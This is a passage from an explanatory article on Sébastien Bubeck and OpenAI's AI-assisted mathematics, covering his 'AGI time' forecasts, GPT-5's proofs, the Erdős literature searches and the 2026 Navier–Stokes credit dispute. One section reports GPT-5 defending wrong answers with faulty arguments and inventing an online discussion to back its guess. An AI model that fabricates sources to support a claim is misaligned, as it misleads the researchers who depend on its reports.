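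In the April 2026 interview, he explained that he cares so much about mathematical reasoning because a proof may take days or years of thought, and one mistake anywhere destroys it. As an illustration, if each step of an argument independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step argument has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and a 1,000-step argument has almost no chance. If a model catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, those chances rise to about 90% and 37%.

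Bubeck hopes that a model that learns to correct itself in mathematics will also correct itself in other fields, much as schools teach mathematics to people who will never write a proof. He said OpenAI's training methods are general and that he fully expects similar progress in every science. He thinks progress appears first in mathematics because its questions are clear and, below research level, its answers are easy to check.

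Answers that are easy to check make good training signals, so models may improve faster in mathematics than in fields where a result takes months to test. Bubeck pointed out that hard problems in biology require laboratory experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports the hope that mathematical skills will transfer to biology and materials science, but success in mathematics alone can't show that they will.

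### AGI time

Bubeck measures progress in what he calls "AGI time", which is how long a person would need to do the thinking that an AI can imitate. If a mathematician would need two working days to prove a lemma and a model produces an equally good proof in 20 minutes, the model has done two days of AGI time on that task.

Bubeck said that models in 2024 could match a high-school student thinking about a problem for a few minutes. By April 2026 he put them at the level of a researcher working for days, perhaps a week. He said he had fallen from his chair four years earlier when Minerva, a Google model, found the line through some given points.

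The measure is easy to grasp, but Bubeck did not say how often a model has to succeed or which tasks count. A model that completes 80% of two-day tasks and 30% of two-week tasks has an AGI time of more than two days if the required success rate is 50%, but less than two days if it is 90%. *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an earlier essay, uses a similar but stricter scale, on which a system reaches a given time only if it beats most human experts who have that long, on most intellectual tasks. A model could reach a week in mathematics by Bubeck's measure and fall far short of a week on the essay's scale.

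Help from people complicates the count further. Bubeck's colleague Ernest Ryu, who was also on the podcast, spent 12 hours with ChatGPT on a problem that he guessed might have taken him a month without it. Ryu corrected the model's mistakes and steered it toward new approaches, so crediting the model with a month would be too generous.

Bubeck compared this way of working to a professor whose student keeps coming back with results. He thought it would rarely be enough for real breakthroughs, which need what OpenAI calls an automated researcher, meaning one or more models working alone for a long time. Ryu said one obstacle is that a chat can hold only a limited amount of text, roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper, while the thinking behind even a short paper may run to many times that. He expected mathematical systems to get around this limit by summarizing earlier work and keeping long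 files of notes, as OpenAI's programming agent Codex already does.

### His forecasts and what has happened since

Bubeck said on the podcast that he doesn't like predicting the future. Extrapolating from the trend of the previous four years, he expected systems that can think for weeks by about April 2027 and for years by about April 2028. He also said that in one or two years models could do more or less everything that human researchers do.

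The first forecast follows from his measure under some simple assumptions. If models managed 10 seconds of human thought in 2022 and a 40-hour working week in 2026, they improved 14,400-fold, or about 11-fold a year. At this rate, they would reach 11 weeks after another year and 120 weeks, a little over two years, after two. If they started at a minute instead, growth was sevenfold a year and the forecasts become 7 weeks and 49 weeks. Both calculations assume that the trend continues, and Bubeck said that nobody knew exactly how to get from days to weeks or months.

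Neither deadline has arrived. In mathematics, the ten major problems and the 722 papers suggest that Bubeck was, if anything, too cautious about how soon breakthroughs would come. His second forecast covers researchers in every field, including those who run experiments, so proofs are weak evidence for it.

Bubeck did not name a year for AGI in the interview, and a system that did everything researchers do might still not meet OpenAI's definition, which covers most paid work. Company heads have made bolder claims. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI. That same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was "probably 3–5 years away". In September 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI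 Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had achieved AGI, though Rakt (2026), in *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique*, notes that this was his personal view.

When the podcast's host mentioned that some scientists expect science to need fewer people, Bubeck called the idea "terrible" and said the world needs more scientists than ever. He worries that researchers will let ChatGPT explain results to them in simple terms and lose the patience to work through hard arguments themselves. Non-mathematicians had already used AI to write long proofs that turned out to be wrong, and he took this as evidence that expertise matters more now.

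That evidence concerns the models of early 2026. In the same interview he said that OpenAI's models were finding mistakes in published papers and asking questions good enough for people to write papers about. If his forecast is right, models will need experts less to catch their errors. His other reason for keeping people in charge applies even if the models improve. He said that people have to decide which problems are worth solving because an AI doesn't suffer from human diseases.

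## AI doing mathematics: the documented cases and the Navier–Stokes dispute

On August 20, 2025, thirteen days after GPT-5 launched, Bubeck gave a recent paper on gradient descent to GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, and asked it to improve the main theorem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and prints the model's proof.

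Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani wrote the paper. On a convex function with smoothness constant L, gradient descent converges if the step size η is below 2/L. They asked when it is also true that no step lowers the function by more than the step before it. This condition holds if the function's values are 100, 60, 35 and 20, because the drops are 40, 25 and 15. It fails if the values are 100, 90 and 60, because the drop grows from 10 to 30.

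The first version of the paper proved that the condition always holds for step sizes up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that it always holds up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for a better step-size condition under the same assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, it produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L.

Let D_k be the drop at step k, and g_k the slope at the point where that step begins. The proof starts from three standard facts about smooth convex functions:

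- D_k ≥ η⟨g_{k+1}, g_k⟩ + (1/2L)‖g_{k+1} − g_k‖²
- D_{k+1} ≤ η‖g_{k+1}‖²
- −η⟨g_k, g_{k+1} − g_k⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖g_{k+1} − g_k‖²

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product of two vectors and ‖a‖ is the length of one. Subtracting the second line from the first, and using the third to bound what is left, gives the key inequality:

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖g_{k+1} − g_k‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the drops cannot grow if η is at most 1.5/L. The human proof of the 1.75/L result weights several inequalities so that certain terms cancel. GPT-5 Pro's argument is closer to a tidier form of the proof in the first version.

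Bubeck checked the proof himself. The second version, with its better result, was already online, so he also read the model's reasoning and found no web search. The model probably hadn't found that version, because its proof stops at 1.5/L and takes a different route. He estimated that some experts could have made the same improvement in hours and most in a few days.

Bubeck also said that this was the first paper he had tried, so he had not picked one success from many failures. But a model that solves only one such problem in ten could still succeed on its first try. He had chosen a theorem that he knew could be improved, in a field on which he had written a textbook, and the paper's first version supplied both a method and the limit to aim for. The test shows that GPT-5 Pro could extend a research proof at least once, but not how often it could do so.

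Bubeck added that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, had derived the optimal 1.75/L without seeing the first version. He gave no details of that run and did not say whether he had ruled out a web search.

Other mathematicians soon tried similar experiments. In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, Salim (2025) worked with GPT-5 Pro on a different lemma about convex functions. The model found the right conjecture and proved part of it. In another part it repeatedly reversed an inequality, treating points outside a ball as inside it, and Salim finished that part himself. He also cites Feldman and Karbasi, who gave the model five open questions in combinatorial optimization and reported that it solved three.

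### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, a successful literature search became an embarrassment for OpenAI. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems across more than 1,500 papers, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them. At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as "open", which roughly means that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found one.

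Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, Bubeck's co-author on the law of robustness, had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem listed as open. It found published solutions to ten. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Bubeck, who had also posted about the ten problems, deleted his post, said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone, and made clear that GPT-5 had found only solutions already in the literature.

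GPT-5's searches were impressive. One problem asks whether a certain kind of region in the plane always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961 by giving a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386, but only in a brief remark between two theorems. Even the published review of his paper didn't mention it. Much of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For another problem, GPT-5 found a theorem on a slightly different question and supplied the short step connecting the two.

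Bubeck and colleagues describe these searches accurately and count them separately from new mathematics. Sawhney knew that such a search can save time because, as a graduate student, he had worked on an Erdős problem that someone had already solved in 1976.

### Four new results and some failures

The same paper, published in November 2025, also presents four new results in mathematics, which the human authors checked. Bubeck worked on two of them. One is about counting small patterns inside trees (networks without loops), and the other answers a question posed at the COLT conference about changing networks. Christian Coester, who had helped Bubeck disprove the randomized k-server conjecture, contributed new limits on online algorithms, which must act before they know what comes next.

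The fourth result settled an Erdős problem that had not been solved before. The problem asks for the largest set of whole numbers up to N in which the product of any two members, plus 1, is divisible by a square larger than 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25, have this property. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225, which is 9 × 25. Sawhney and Sellke proved that for large N no set with this property is larger. They combined one new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions that three people had posted on Bloom's site.

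Bubeck and colleagues called these contributions "modest in scope but profound in implication". The scope was modest, as they said, but the claim about profound implications was a prediction.

They also reported that GPT-5 could make mistakes confidently and then defend them. When the physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked it for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, it answered after five minutes that there were only trivial ones. It found the others only after he gave it the simpler version without the black hole. When two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked about the smallest number of checks that a certain code needs, GPT-5 defended its guess with a series of faulty arguments. At one point it invented an online discussion in which one of them had asked the same question and received the answer it was arguing for.

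These cases show what GPT-5 could do when experts chose the problems and caught the errors. Because the paper's authors chose which cases to include, it can't show how often a mathematician would get useful help.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

In May 2026, seven months after the Erdős embarrassment, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, one of his best-known open problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives somewhat more. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, but the model showed that some can.

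The ten major results came out in August and drew complaints about credit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that OpenAI's result on sphere packing relied on a paper he published in 2016, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of public statements. He accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others". OpenAI said it would make updates in line with academic practice. In October it released 372 families of results across the 722 papers.

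No group of experts could quickly check that many papers by hand. OpenAI therefore accompanies many of its proofs with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

In a result from December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many, a stronger claim than the one Lean reportedly checked.

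OpenAI reached the result by two routes. Kim Morrison had helped develop the tools for one of them in earlier research. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was "very excited" to see those tools used, but noted that only the other route had a Lean proof so far. Morrison joked that the unchecked argument might be nonsense and invited people to help write the missing code.

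### How a smooth push can break the equations

Bubeck's team became famous outside mathematics on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather.

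The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (blow-up). Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, works against blow-up by evening out differences in speed. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer described a real fluid.

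In forced blow-up, something pushes on the fluid from outside, as a propeller does. An infinite push would produce infinite speed, so the official problem requires the force to be smooth and well-behaved throughout. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that blows up under such a force, for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and its speed becomes unbounded in finite time while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

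The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner strand. Kinetic energy depends on mass and the square of speed. If the speed doubles while the fast region shrinks to an eighth of its volume, the energy in that region falls by half, so unlimited speed doesn't require unlimited energy. The hard part was keeping the force smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become very large, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

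The official problem allows four kinds of answer. Two would prove that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two, which OpenAI proved, establish that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's result therefore counts as a full solution, but on its own it doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they built blow-ups from an infinite series of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one. By 2023 they had a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They still needed to make the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote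 the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

OpenAI set an internal model to work on September 1 after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The model ran as many copies, or agents, which could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 agents first found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of around 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Quanta Magazine reports that Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

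People chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, and had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, pass the best ideas between groups. Bubeck said that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, the staff managed agents that did the mathematics themselves, which is much closer to the "automated researcher" he had described in April than to a professor guiding a student.

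The Clay Institute's rules for the million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who works on these equations, warned five days before the announcement that a solution produced mainly by AI could damage the field. A hard problem is valuable partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it, and he feared that an AI solution would end that work without adding much understanding.

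### The dispute over credit

Just before midnight on September 7, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a closely related result. They proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two other fluid models, and checked the proofs in Lean. They built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Tao called it "a remarkable achievement" and saw no obstacle in principle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes.

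Buckmaster also published a statement about two calls on September 6 with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician. Alpöge was on neither call. Buckmaster wrote that he learned on the calls that OpenAI had proved forced blow-up for Navier–Stokes by the route he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, and that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing of their work. Bubeck had said the proof took "very little human input", but Buckmaster wrote that this turned out to be untrue. He also wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that he took a remark about his own career as a threat. Buckmaster declined OpenAI's proposals for publishing the results.

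Bubeck first called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and gave his own version on September 8. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* covers both accounts. Bubeck said he had approached the pair to coordinate their announcements, and he confirmed that a circulating text message was genuine. In it, he told Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Bubeck said he learned only on the call that the pair had solved Euler rather than Navier–Stokes.

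According to Bubeck, they then discussed whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. He said then that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He also said that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster and Alpöge described their collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement by either employer.

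Bubeck and Buckmaster may disagree less about authorship than their tone suggests. Bubeck's denial concerns Buckmaster and Alpöge's own paper. If Buckmaster meant the proposed rewrite of OpenAI's proof, then in both accounts Bubeck wanted to keep Alpöge's name off it because of Alpöge's job. They still disagree about whether Bubeck was reasonably worried about a competitor or was pressuring Buckmaster to abandon a colleague.

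Bubeck said he made the career remark after the call had turned hostile and Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. He had responded by asking why a person would put a career at risk by doing that. He apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had withdrawn the remark on the spot. Less than half an hour after Bubeck's post, Sam Altman wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". Altman had spent much of the weekend talking to them, but he heads the company under criticism, so his support adds little independent evidence.

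Altman and OpenAI confirmed that rumors had prompted the effort. This supports Buckmaster's account of the timing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took the pair's ideas. At a press briefing, Bubeck said his team "did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and that the proofs "differ significantly". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* nevertheless reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

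The similarity may be innocent, because both efforts drew on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The Euler result also counts in OpenAI's favor. It covers the case with no outside force, which the pair had not solved, so the agents were capable of major work on fluids beyond what the pair had done.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI trained the model on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. Buckmaster said the two had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked on the calls whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and said he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that this was unlikely, but that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Popular AI reports that by default OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts, but not business accounts, and that personal users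 can opt out. The timing also allows for it, since the pair had a Lean-checked Euler proof by August 22 and OpenAI began training the new model on August 28.

Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether other researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work when the company might compete with them.

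TNW lists three things that could settle the question of data: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on that material, and the agents' logs, if OpenAI releases them. When TNW wrote, no independent process had tested the competing accounts of the calls. No inquiry, correction or settlement appears to have followed by early December.
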